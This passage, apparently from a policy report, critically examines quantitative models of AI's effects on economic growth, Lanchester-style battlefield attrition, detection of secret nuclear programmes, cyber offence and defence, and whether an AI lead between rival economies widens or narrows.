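All these calculations start from an assumed rate of AI improvement. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects that rate to the economy. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate research, where economists use such models to link emissions, warming and output in one set of equations.

In the GATE model, investment raises effective compute. The compute available for training and running AI determines what share of tasks AI can automate and how much work it can do on each. Automation raises output, and a richer economy has more money and more reason to invest in AI. The model also includes obstacles such as slow-growing sectors, the difficulty of expanding investment quickly, and limited energy.

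This makes the capability path endogenous, so an energy shortage that cuts investment also slows AI. But it requires many more uncertain inputs, including the computing power needed to automate each further share of tasks.

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, uses a simpler loop to compare two imagined futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents work on their own and can replace people completely. Output is

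Y = K^0.35 × [A × (human workers + ω × AI agents)]^0.65,

where K is now ordinary capital, A is the level of technology and ω is the number of workers that one agent can replace, between 1 and 10. The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing equipment, and society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on adding to that stock. Computing power gets 15% cheaper each year until it costs 1% of its 2025 price. Agents also do research, which raises A. In Tool World there are no agents, and AI merely makes human researchers 10 to 90% more productive.

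Sytsma runs the model 1,000 times with inputs drawn from wide ranges.

| Average over all runs | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| GDP in 2045 compared with no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows by an average of 5.8% a year, compared with 2.0% for Tool World's. Sytsma variously describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times as large as Tool World's. A few extreme runs account for much of that ratio. Twenty years of growth at the average rates would make Agent World's economy only 2.1 times as large, and growth at the median rates would make it about 1.7 times as large. For a planner interested in a typical run, 1.7 is the better figure to use.

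The comparison also favours agents by design. Tools in this model help researchers but never make an accountant or a nurse more productive, so Tool World leaves out the gains that Acemoglu measured. Agents are assumed to be perfect substitutes for people, so no task becomes a bottleneck. Sytsma acknowledges that this may overstate growth, and also assumes that agents are safe and that the transition causes no disruption. The result depends most on how many agents a unit of computing power can support, and the range for that number spans a factor of a thousand.

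In runs where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, annual growth in 2045 is more than 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World, while runs with a small share of agents gain little. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits, but the share of agents results from cheap and plentiful computing power, which also raises growth directly. A government that replaced its researchers with agents but lacked that computing power could not expect the same gain.

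### Economists' forecasts for a stated level of AI

Another method is to describe a level of AI capability to experts and ask them what effects they expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic co-authors, does this for the United States. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

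The median respondent in every group expects large advances in AI by 2030, but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically project 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. In the survey's rapid-progress scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expect annual growth to rise to around 4%, and the share of adults working or seeking work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI.

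In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI does less than a third of workers' tasks and no physical work, yet growth reaches 15%. The economists consider AI that can do more, but expect about a quarter of that growth. This is partly because their rapid scenario describes only what AI can do, while the extreme scenario also specifies that people use it for 60% of the tasks it can affect. Economists who expect slow adoption can therefore predict moderate growth even with the rapid scenario's technology.

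*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a common explanation for the huge range of published estimates, attributing it largely to AI researchers anticipating AGI while most economists do not. It also points out that the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models, which is a fair criticism. However, the survey finds that disagreement over GDP growth in 2030 comes more from differing beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI than from differing beliefs about AI progress. Better capability forecasts alone would therefore leave much of the dispute unsettled. The conditional answers are also imprecise. According to a passage of the study quoted on the blog Bayesian Investor, two people who choose the rapid scenario may be imagining AI systems with quite different abilities.

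### Explosive growth or a slow last task

Some economists and AI researchers expect growth to keep accelerating, far beyond anything in history. Their main argument is that people are the scarce input in today's economy. If AI can do any job, companies can produce more workers by building more computers, the extra output pays for more computers, and automated researchers keep improving the technology. Sytsma cites a 2024 paper by Jones in which growth stays manageable if AI progress still needs human labour, but can become explosive if AI researchers can in effect copy themselves.

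The opposing argument starts from the bottleneck formula, which implies that once most tasks are cheap, the economy can grow only about as fast as people get better at the rest. In a 2019 paper that Sytsma also describes, Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that AI could in theory produce ever-faster growth, but that tasks that still need people might limit it. In 2021 William Nordhaus looked for signs of this acceleration and concluded that it was not imminent.

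The formula is more compatible with explosive growth than sceptics sometimes suggest. At an elasticity of 0.5, growth of 30% a year from automation alone requires AI to make about 12% of the remaining human tasks free each year. That pace of automation is extremely fast, but the formula does not rule it out. If AI made all cognitive work free but took over no physical work, output would still rise to about seven times its starting value before levelling off, enough for 14 years of growth at 15% a year.

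A bottleneck therefore limits the level output can reach before it limits the rate of growth. The obstacles that matter in the next few years are slow adoption, limited capital and the time people need to change jobs. The evidence for all three is much stronger than the evidence for automated workers that can multiply freely, which favours the sceptics up to 2030. After that, the outcome depends heavily on robots, because physical work is the largest group of tasks that today's AI systems cannot do.

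The same disagreement appears in reactions to recent scenarios. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind is sceptical of both the 50% growth that a proposal called Plan A projects for 2032 and the rapid adoption behind it. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI approvingly called Plan A the most accelerationist plan yet set out in detail. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), Pethokoukis finds the economics of AI 2040, the sequel to AI 2027, unconvincing even if one accepts its assumptions about technology.

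An analyst can represent both positions in one model by giving physical work its own capability path and letting σ vary. Spending data could then help the analyst choose between them. If the sceptics are right, a growing share of spending should go to work that only people can do, such as repairs and care, and the price of that work should rise relative to other prices. If that share starts to fall because machines are taking over the work, the ceiling on output is rising.

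## From AI capability to military effectiveness

There is no agreed formula for converting an AI system's capability into military power, because armed forces have no equivalent of prices, which let analysts add legal work, repairs and software into one figure for an economy. The value of a thousand extra drones depends on the enemy, the terrain and what each side is trying to achieve, so they can decide one war and make no difference in another.

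Technologies also depend on one another. OpenAI's paper on international security mentions the steamships and quinine that extended the military reach of European states. Measuring only the ships would have missed quinine's contribution. The paper compares the uncertainty about AI with that of the early Cold War, when adapting the security order to new technologies took decades of work and entire new disciplines.

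How quickly states adapt also matters, as Black, Eken and colleagues conclude in *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024). *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) counts regulation, talent, data and computing power among the factors that determine military competitiveness. A complete formula would need a value for each. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that much of the debate about military AI holds the nature of war constant. Scenarios can repeat this mistake by projecting yearly improvements in AI without changing how battles are fought.

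Even a single AI system can be hard to assess. The US Defense Department cannot yet confidently predict what AI algorithms will do in sensitive uses, such as networks that connect sensors to weapons, according to an analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). Researchers have therefore modelled only parts of the link between capability and power, and the most developed work covers attrition in battle, secret nuclear programmes and cyberattacks.

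### Numbers against quality

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), examines the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and cyber defence. Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary and say that researchers are only beginning to understand how AI will change fighting. They advise the US military to look for ways to use AI for mass, deception, delegated command and resilience against cyberattack.

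ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports that AI is expected to favour quantity over quality. In its example, 300 autonomous fighters lose to 950 cheaper drones, even though each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The example uses a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the result step by step. Suppose a red force of R units fights a green force of G units, and each red unit destroys r enemies per hour while each green unit destroys g. Then

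rate of red losses = g × G

rate of green losses = r × R.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that

r × R² − g × G²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, red wins. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength equals the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to get through.

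The square law assumes aimed fire. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a larger force fires more, but it also loses more, since each incoming shell is more likely to hit something. The quantity that stays constant is then r × R − g × G, with r and g adjusted for the area over which each side's units are spread. Under this linear law, doubling the quality of a force has the same effect as doubling its size.

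In the RAND example, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, under the square law, and the drones have 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. Under the linear law, the fighters have a strength of 2,700 against 950, so they destroy every drone and lose about 106 aircraft. ScienceBlog says that the swarm wins every time, but even under the square law the win is narrow, and 900 drones would only tie. It also says the fighters can kill nine enemies for every loss. If they kept up that rate against 950 drones, they would win, because a fixed ratio of kills to losses gives the linear law. Under the square law, they kill nine drones per loss only when the two sides are equal in number, and they start this battle at 2.8 per loss.

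The choice of law matters even more when quality rises over time. The table assumes that one side's unit quality doubles every year while the other side's stays the same.

| Years | Ratio of unit quality | Numbers needed to compensate, square law | Numbers needed to compensate, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
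| 4 | 16 | 4 times | 16 times |

An industrial power might build four times as many aircraft as its rival, but hardly sixteen times as many. But if both sides improve at the same pace and one is a year behind, the quality ratio stays at 2. To match the leader, the follower needs only 1.4 times as many aircraft under the square law, or twice as many under the linear law, no matter how long the race lasts.

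RAND's researchers suggest that a quality ratio of about nine to one is the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. ScienceBlog reports that they took the figure from the Me 262, Germany's first jet fighter, which had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. If quality doubled every year, the ratio would pass that limit in a little over three years. The limit is plausible for aircraft, since better software does not give a missile more fuel or a radar more power. But it comes from one comparison between piloted aircraft, so a scenario should treat it as an assumption and also show what happens without it.

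RAND's case for numbers also rests on cost. An autonomous aircraft needs no life support or pilot training, and armed forces could store it for years like a missile. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Under the square law, three times as many robotic fighters would offset a J-20 force at 64% of its cost. Under the linear law, it would take nine times as many, at 1.9 times the cost. The comparison also assumes that the rival flies crewed jets, and a rival that removed its own pilots would save money too.

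AI could also make a force stronger without improving any weapon. MacKay considers forces in which one unit in four supports the other three. If AI could do all of that support work as well as those units do, a third more units could fight. That would raise the force's strength by 78% under the square law and 33% under the linear law. Much support work is planning, paperwork and analysis, so current AI systems may help there sooner than in combat.

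### Where attrition equations fail

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) lists the conditions for Lanchester's square law: both forces are exposed to each other's fire, every unit can target the enemy directly, and neither side receives reinforcements. Commanders try hard to avoid such a battle when it would go badly for them.

MacKay shows how much their choices matter, using the example of a green force that has half as many units as red, each three times as effective. Green loses if everyone fights at once. With the same forces, green wins with nearly 60% of its units left if it can split the reds into two halves and fight them one after the other. An AI system that helped green arrange the split would therefore be worth more than a moderate improvement in its weapons, but the equations have no term for arranging the split.

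Superior technology can change which law applies. MacKay describes a small, very effective force that always has plenty of targets, while its opponent is too crowded to use all its weapons. The early part of that battle more closely follows the linear law, even though both sides aim their fire. In such a battle, the 300 fighters might do well at first against the 950 drones.

The equations fit historical data poorly. Analysts have applied them to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the war in Ukraine, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). MacKay reports a poor fit for Kursk and the Ardennes, partly because the battles with good records were usually a series of small engagements. In a generalised version, strength equals quality multiplied by numbers raised to a power α, which is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. One analysis MacKay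 cites, covering many battles, implies an α of 0.7. At that value, a side would need about 52 times the numbers to offset a sixteenfold quality advantage. Other studies give very different values, and MacKay concludes that this kind of model is of little use for predicting a particular battle.

*Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites an analysis of historical land battles in which attackers' casualties were proportional to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power 0.685. Doubling the number of attackers would therefore raise their losses by about 61%, whereas the square law predicts lower losses for a larger force. This may be partly because commanders send more troops where they expect heavy resistance.

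Nobody can estimate r and g from past battles for weapons that don't exist yet. Even a correct attrition estimate can be a poor measure of progress in a war. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* gives the example of the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, whose strategy measured progress by enemy body counts. In a scenario, Lanchester's laws are most useful for testing how much a conclusion depends on the conditions of combat. RAND's preference for greater numbers holds for open battles with aimed fire and cheap robots, but the case for it is much weaker elsewhere.

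### Hiding, finding and command

A force must find its targets before it can aim at them, so RAND's second competition affects the first. AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts. RAND's researchers nevertheless expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps worsen, because AI can also manage deception. ScienceBlog describes their idea of "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage and generate fake radio traffic.

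Suppose an army hides 100 missile launchers among 900 decoys. The enemy's AI recognises 90% of the launchers but also mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers. This gives the enemy 90 real targets and 90 false ones, so half of its strikes hit launchers. With 9,000 decoys, there are 900 false targets, and only one strike in eleven hits a launcher. Halving the rate at which the AI mistakes decoys for launchers cancels out a doubling of the decoys. If detection improves quickly every year, the army has to keep adding decoys or make them harder to tell apart from real launchers.

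RAND supports its view by noting that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. This gives RAND's view only limited support, since approximate answers are often good enough to aim a weapon, and planning the best deception may be just as hard. RAND also argues, much more convincingly, that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it doesn't have, but this applies only as long as the hider can keep the information from the enemy's sensors.

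Geist and Blumenthal (2019) already argued in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection were winning. Geist also co-authored the 2026 RAND report, so the two sources are not independent. In *Offset X Evolved* (2025), SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, sees battlefields becoming more transparent, which it says favours defence but also raises the risk of a pre-emptive attack. Both views could be right for different targets, since a surface ship has few places to hide, while a truck can look like thousands of other trucks.

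RAND's advice to pursue both mass and deception works best if only one side follows it. MacKay notes that well-hidden tanks can use aimed fire while forcing the enemy to fire blindly. If both sides hide well, neither can aim, the battle moves towards Lanchester's linear law, and the advantage of numbers shrinks. An analyst should therefore give more weight to numbers in later years if they assume detection improves, and more weight to quality if they assume deception improves.

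RAND's researchers expect less change in command. They think militaries will keep mission command, the existing practice in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect AI to replace it with a single system directing everything or with swarms that make all their own decisions, because headquarters and forward units each know things the other doesn't, however well either can think. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, similarly treat unequal information as a pillar of mission command and propose using AI to condense reports going up and guidance going down.

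This conclusion depends on communications more than on AI. If a force could send everything its sensors recorded to headquarters without interruption, most of the difference in knowledge would disappear. Enemy jamming makes that unlikely in a major war, so the conclusion seems fairly reliable for such wars, but less so for operations against an opponent who cannot interfere with the force's communications.

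### Hiding a nuclear weapons programme

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models secret nuclear weapons development as a race between technology that helps a state build and conceal a programme and technology that helps others detect it. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a prediction.

They give concealment a score P, which starts at 20, and detection a score D, which starts at 50. The scores have no units, and only the difference between them matters. Concealment improves along an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120:

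P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 × e^(−g × t)).

The growth rate g is 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19 a year. Early in the curve, these rates correspond roughly to doubling every three years, every 25 months and every seven months. Detection improves only in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance that inspectors or intelligence services detect a secret programme is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D))).

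An earlier formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but this version fits the text. Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance a year of secretly trying to build a weapon, which gives 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years. They get their main results by multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection and adding up ten years. The table's dates for the two faster cases are calculated from their formulas.

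| Growth rate g | Concealment overtakes detection | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | after 6.3 years | 0.17 | 16% |
| 0.33 | after 4.4 years | 0.26 | 23% |
| 1.19 | after 1.1 years | 0.40 | 33% |

The values 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 are the average numbers of undetected attempts worldwide over ten years. The paper first introduces this quantity as a cumulative probability, which can mislead readers. A value of 0.40 does not mean that a given programme has a 40% chance of staying hidden, or that there is a 40% chance of a new nuclear power.

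These results depend mostly on the dates in the second column. Detection is almost certain until concealment catches up, but its probability falls to about 12% once concealment is 10 points ahead. Undetected attempts then accumulate at close to 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, a year. Multiplying 0.045 by the number of years in which concealment leads reproduces all three results to within about 0.01. At that rate, the total could not exceed 0.45 in a decade, however fast AI improved.

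The starting point is too optimistic about detection. At the initial scores, the formula implies that about one attempt in 180,000 escapes detection. Allison and Herzog themselves cite an international safeguards target of about 90% detection and describe how inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991. If one attempt in ten escaped detection today, the expected number of undetected attempts over a decade would be 0.05, even without any progress in AI.

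### If detection speeds up too

Allison and Herzog assume detection will improve slowly because past improvements usually followed crises. The discovery of Iraq's programme, for example, led to stronger inspection rights. Promising detection algorithms may also sit unused for years because of validation rules or worries about sovereignty.

They test the assumption with a detection "moonshot", in which governments invest early and make three larger improvements of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. They also combine sensor data better, which makes detection more sensitive to the gap between the detection and concealment scores. Undetected attempts fall from 0.17 to almost zero with the slowest concealment growth, from 0.26 to 0.13 with the middle rate, and only from 0.40 to 0.39 with the fastest. The last result follows almost directly from the scores, because the moonshot raises detection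 to 82 while fast-growing concealment passes 100 before year 3.

The moonshot still improves detection in steps. Suppose instead that detection follows the same kind of curve as concealment, with the same ceiling of 120 and its own growth rate h. Concealment then overtakes detection after

1.27 / (g − h) years.

| Growth rate of detection h | Overtaking date, g = 0.33 | Overtaking date, g = 1.19 |
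|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.1 | 5.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.2 | 9.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.33 | never | 1.5 years |
| 1.06 | never | 9.8 years |

When g is 0.33, the paper's result depends heavily on the assumption that detection doesn't speed up. If detection grows at 0.2 a year, still well below the pace of concealment, the expected number of undetected attempts falls from 0.26 to about 0.03. When g is 1.19 and detection grows at 0.33 a year, the expected number is about 0.38. Detection would have to double about every eight months to keep up for most of the decade.

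The fast rate is the least well supported. It comes from a trend in which some AI capabilities double every seven months, and the model applies that trend to everything a secret programme needs. AI's usefulness for designs and calculations might grow that quickly, but enriching uranium still takes machines, electricity and buildings, which leave traces. The middle rate is partly based on the 25 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models, which is a gap between releases rather than a measured doubling time.

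Allison and Herzog consider the objection that states may struggle to build new technology into nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI spreads quickly and that many states already have people who can use it, just as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. But a weapons programme cannot simply buy enriched uranium the way drone racers could buy parts. Inspectors can also use the same AI, so a fair comparison would assume a delay in adopting it for both inspectors and weapons programmes.

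Human decisions affect the result more than any of this. In another version of the model, states become more willing to try once concealment is far ahead, and the rate of attempts can rise fourfold. With the fastest growth, expected undetected attempts then rise from 0.40 to 1.44, and the moonshot reduces them to 0.90. Allison and Herzog say they based the parameters behind this increase on plausibility, not precedent. They also say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve undetected attempts when AI grows fastest, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6%. The model is most useful for comparing when one technology overtakes the other. Its totals depend too much on guesses to be used as probabilities in a wider scenario.

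### Cyber operations

In cyber operations, researchers can measure an AI system's capability more directly, because they can have it attack a realistic replica of a target. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, uses a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Such a test measures how many steps a system completes on average and how often it completes all 32.

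The average number of steps completed and the share of attacks finished can give different impressions of progress. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step job, that one failure ends the attempt. With 95% success per step, a system completes 15 of the 32 steps on average and finishes 19% of its attacks. With 98%, it completes 23 steps and finishes 52%. The average rises by half, while complete attacks become almost three times as common. The share finished matters more to an attacker who needs to reach the end, and one success may be enough if failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed.

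A simulated network cannot show whether an attack would matter in a war. Defenders of a real network may notice the intrusion, disconnect machines or restore a backup. An attacker also needs to know which system to disrupt and when, and the disruption has to hurt the enemy enough to change its behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. Sulmeyer expects AI to change this mainly by easing the shortage of experts, which he considers the tightest limit so far.

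Tests on simulated networks are useful evidence because they measure whether AI can do some of those experts' work. But Sulmeyer identifies three characteristics that have kept cyber operations tactical and does not expect AI to affect them equally.

Defenders can use the same AI. According to RAND, attackers currently have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code. If AI helped programmers write software with far fewer flaws, defenders would gain more than attackers. But an attacker who took control of an AI security monitor could use it to reach the whole network, so RAND's optimism about cyber defence depends on the AI systems themselves being secure.

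In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a different model to explain how the advantage could change direction as attackers and defenders both invest more. They use contest success functions, which give the likely outcome of a conflict from each side's investment. In simple models of both ground invasions and cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

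A simple calculation reproduces the pattern for software. Take a program with 100 hidden flaws, and suppose that attackers and defenders search for them independently. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so an attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed. If x is the total search effort on each side, each side finds a given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−x). The expected number of usable flaws is

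100 × (1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−x).

The table starts with x at 0.1 and doubles it every year for both sides. The last column assumes that users install fixes a year after defenders find the flaws.

| Year | Share of flaws each side has found | Flaws the attacker can use | Usable flaws if fixes take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 18% | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 33% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 55% | 25 | 37 |
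| 4 | 80% | 16 | 36 |
| 5 | 96% | 4 | 19 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2 | 4 |

Both sides always search equally hard, but the attacker's position improves for three years and then quickly gets worse. At first, most flaws the attacker finds are still unknown to the defender, but later both sides have found nearly everything. Comparing AI systems from years 0 and 2 would correctly show that AI favoured attack over that period, but from year 3 to year 5 it favoured defence.

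The defender also recovers later than the average number of usable flaws suggests. In year 5 the attacker has only four usable flaws on average, but the chance of having at least one is still 98%. In year 6 that chance falls to about 15% if defenders fix flaws immediately but is still 98% with the one-year delay, so slow patching leaves the defender exposed for at least another year.

The calculation leaves out new flaws, which programmers and AI systems add whenever they write more code. If they add flaws faster than defenders remove them, the results the table shows for later years will not occur. Some equipment, especially in factories, power stations and weapons, also cannot be updated quickly. A scenario should therefore project the security of office networks and of such equipment separately, because office networks may already be getting safer while the equipment is still becoming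 easier to attack.

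## Whether a lead between rival economies shrinks or grows

A country that leads in AI can lose its lead as rivals copy its methods, or extend it with the money, data and computing power it brings. Past leads have eroded, as when Britain lost its early monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. Economists call it convergence when such a gap narrows and divergence when it widens. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), models when an AI lead would shrink and when it would grow.

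A decisive economic advantage is a lead that feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the leading country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

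### Four gaps and how they feed each other

Sytsma's model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (T), deployment (D), AI hardware (H) and other capital (K). Technology is how productive each unit of labour is, and deployment is how much AI labour the economy uses for each human worker. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means twice as much and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The equations are

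rate of change of T = φ + λT × T + β × min(D, H)

rate of change of D = ξ + ρ × T + λD × D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

rate of change of H = ψ + μ × Y + λH × H

Y = 0.3 × K + 0.7 × (T + D),

where Y is the gap in income per person. If D is larger than H, the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants to use, and H replaces D in the income equation.

| Term | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
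|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λT | Rate at which the technology gap fades (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λD | Rate at which the deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λH | Rate at which the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Improvement in technology from running AI at scale | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Extra deployment that better technology brings | 0 to 1 |
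| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Extra hardware that higher income pays for | 0.003 to 0.1 |

All the rates are per year, so a λT of −0.14 halves the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affects it. Historical data give some support for the ranges of the three λ terms, except for the positive values of λT. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma lets them range from no effect to a dominant one.

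Capital can adjust quickly or slowly. If it adjusts quickly and financing costs are equal, the capital gap K and the income gap Y both equal T + D. If it adjusts slowly, K moves 7 to 12% of the way towards Y each year. A leader with twice the follower's productivity then has only 1.6 times the follower's income at first, and approaches twice as investment catches up. Hardware can be slack or binding at either speed, which gives four cases.

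| | Slack hardware | Binding hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Better technology and wider deployment reinforce each other, and income follows at once | Income buys the hardware that allows more deployment and learning |
| Slow capital | The lead diverges under the same condition, but the income gap opens later | The same investment loop runs with a delay |

A single simulation can move between cases, for instance when deployment outgrows the supply of chips.

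### Two fading gaps that keep each other alive

In the simplest case, with fast capital and slack hardware, a lead can grow even though each part of it would fade by itself. Suppose the head starts have ended, the technology and deployment gaps each decay at 0.1 a year, and each feeds the other at rate b. If the gaps are equal, both change at a rate of b − 0.1. They shrink toward zero by 5% a year if b = 0.05, but if b = 0.15 they grow by 5% a year and double in about 14 years. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. At that growth rate, a leader with twice the follower's technology would have four times as much after 14 years and 16 times as much after 28.

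In general, the lead shrinks only if

λT + λD < 0 and λT × λD > β × ρ.

The lead shrinks only if the gaps fade on balance when left alone, and fade fast enough to outweigh how much they reinforce each other. In the example, the product of the fading rates is 0.01, so the lead grows when b² is above 0.01.

A leader that begins with better technology but no more deployment than its rival has a less obvious path.

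| Years | Technology gap, b = 0.05 | Technology gap, b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 79% |
| 10 | 41% | 87% |
| 20 | 21% | 136% |
| 30 | 12% | 224% |

In both columns, the technology gap narrows for the first five years. With b = 0.15, the deployment gap grows over the same period and later makes the technology gap widen again. During those years, a follower that watched only the quality of AI models would think it was catching up in both cases.

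Binding hardware changes the condition. Deployment can then grow only as fast as the leader adds chips and data centres, and the lead diverges if

β × μ > λT × (λH + μ).

With λT = −0.1, λD = λH = −0.2, β = ρ = 0.5 and μ = 0.05, the log gap would double every two years if hardware were plentiful. If hardware is the binding constraint, the gap still grows but takes 20 years to double. The lead would shrink if μ fell below about 0.033, so that income bought less new hardware. A chip shortage therefore greatly slows the leader but does not necessarily help the follower catch up.

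### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with each run covering 20 years and each parameter drawn evenly from its range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. The main threshold was a hundredfold income gap, which implies that the leader grows about 26 percentage points faster than the follower each year for two decades.

| Head start | Capital | Lead shrinks | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
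|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start makes a growing lead much larger but hardly changes whether it grows. Of all the runs, 51% reached the hundredfold gap. In the middle group, the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years, so a lead that diverges mathematically can still grow too slowly to matter to a planner.

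Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λT, meaning that better AI directly speeds up further AI progress. In another 80, the gap came mainly from reinvesting income in hardware. Only two runs reached it through learning and deployment alone, because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware limit. A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

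The 51% depends heavily on the range for λT. Values are drawn uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so λT is positive in about five runs out of eight. With the other ranges as they are, every positive value leads to divergence, so the input ranges alone ensure that the lead grows in more than 60% of runs. Splitting the published totals by the sign of λT gives roughly the following.

| Technology gap by itself | Runs | Lead shrinks | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
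|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds itself (λT above 0) | about 2,500 | none | 22% | 78% |
| Fades (λT below 0) | about 1,500 | 56% | 38% | 5% |

An analyst who doubts that AI research can sustain its own acceleration should use the second row, where extreme dominance is rare. In the earlier equation for software progress, a small gap between two equally resourced countries widens only if the research loop is above its threshold, which is less likely than not based on the estimates so far. Sytsma presents the ranges as a way to explore possibilities, so the 51% is not the probability that one country will dominate.

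The upper limit of 0.50 is also shaky. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader. Together, these assumptions give an extra growth rate of about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies λT by the existing gap, so the leader's advantage starts small and becomes enormous. Once its technology is a hundred times better, a λT of 0.5 alone would multiply the technology ratio by ten every year.

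### When the follower responds

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could still adopt after the leader had become five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and restricted access to platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20, as a share of the runs that would otherwise have reached it.

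| Response at a fivefold gap | Self-reinforcing technology | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
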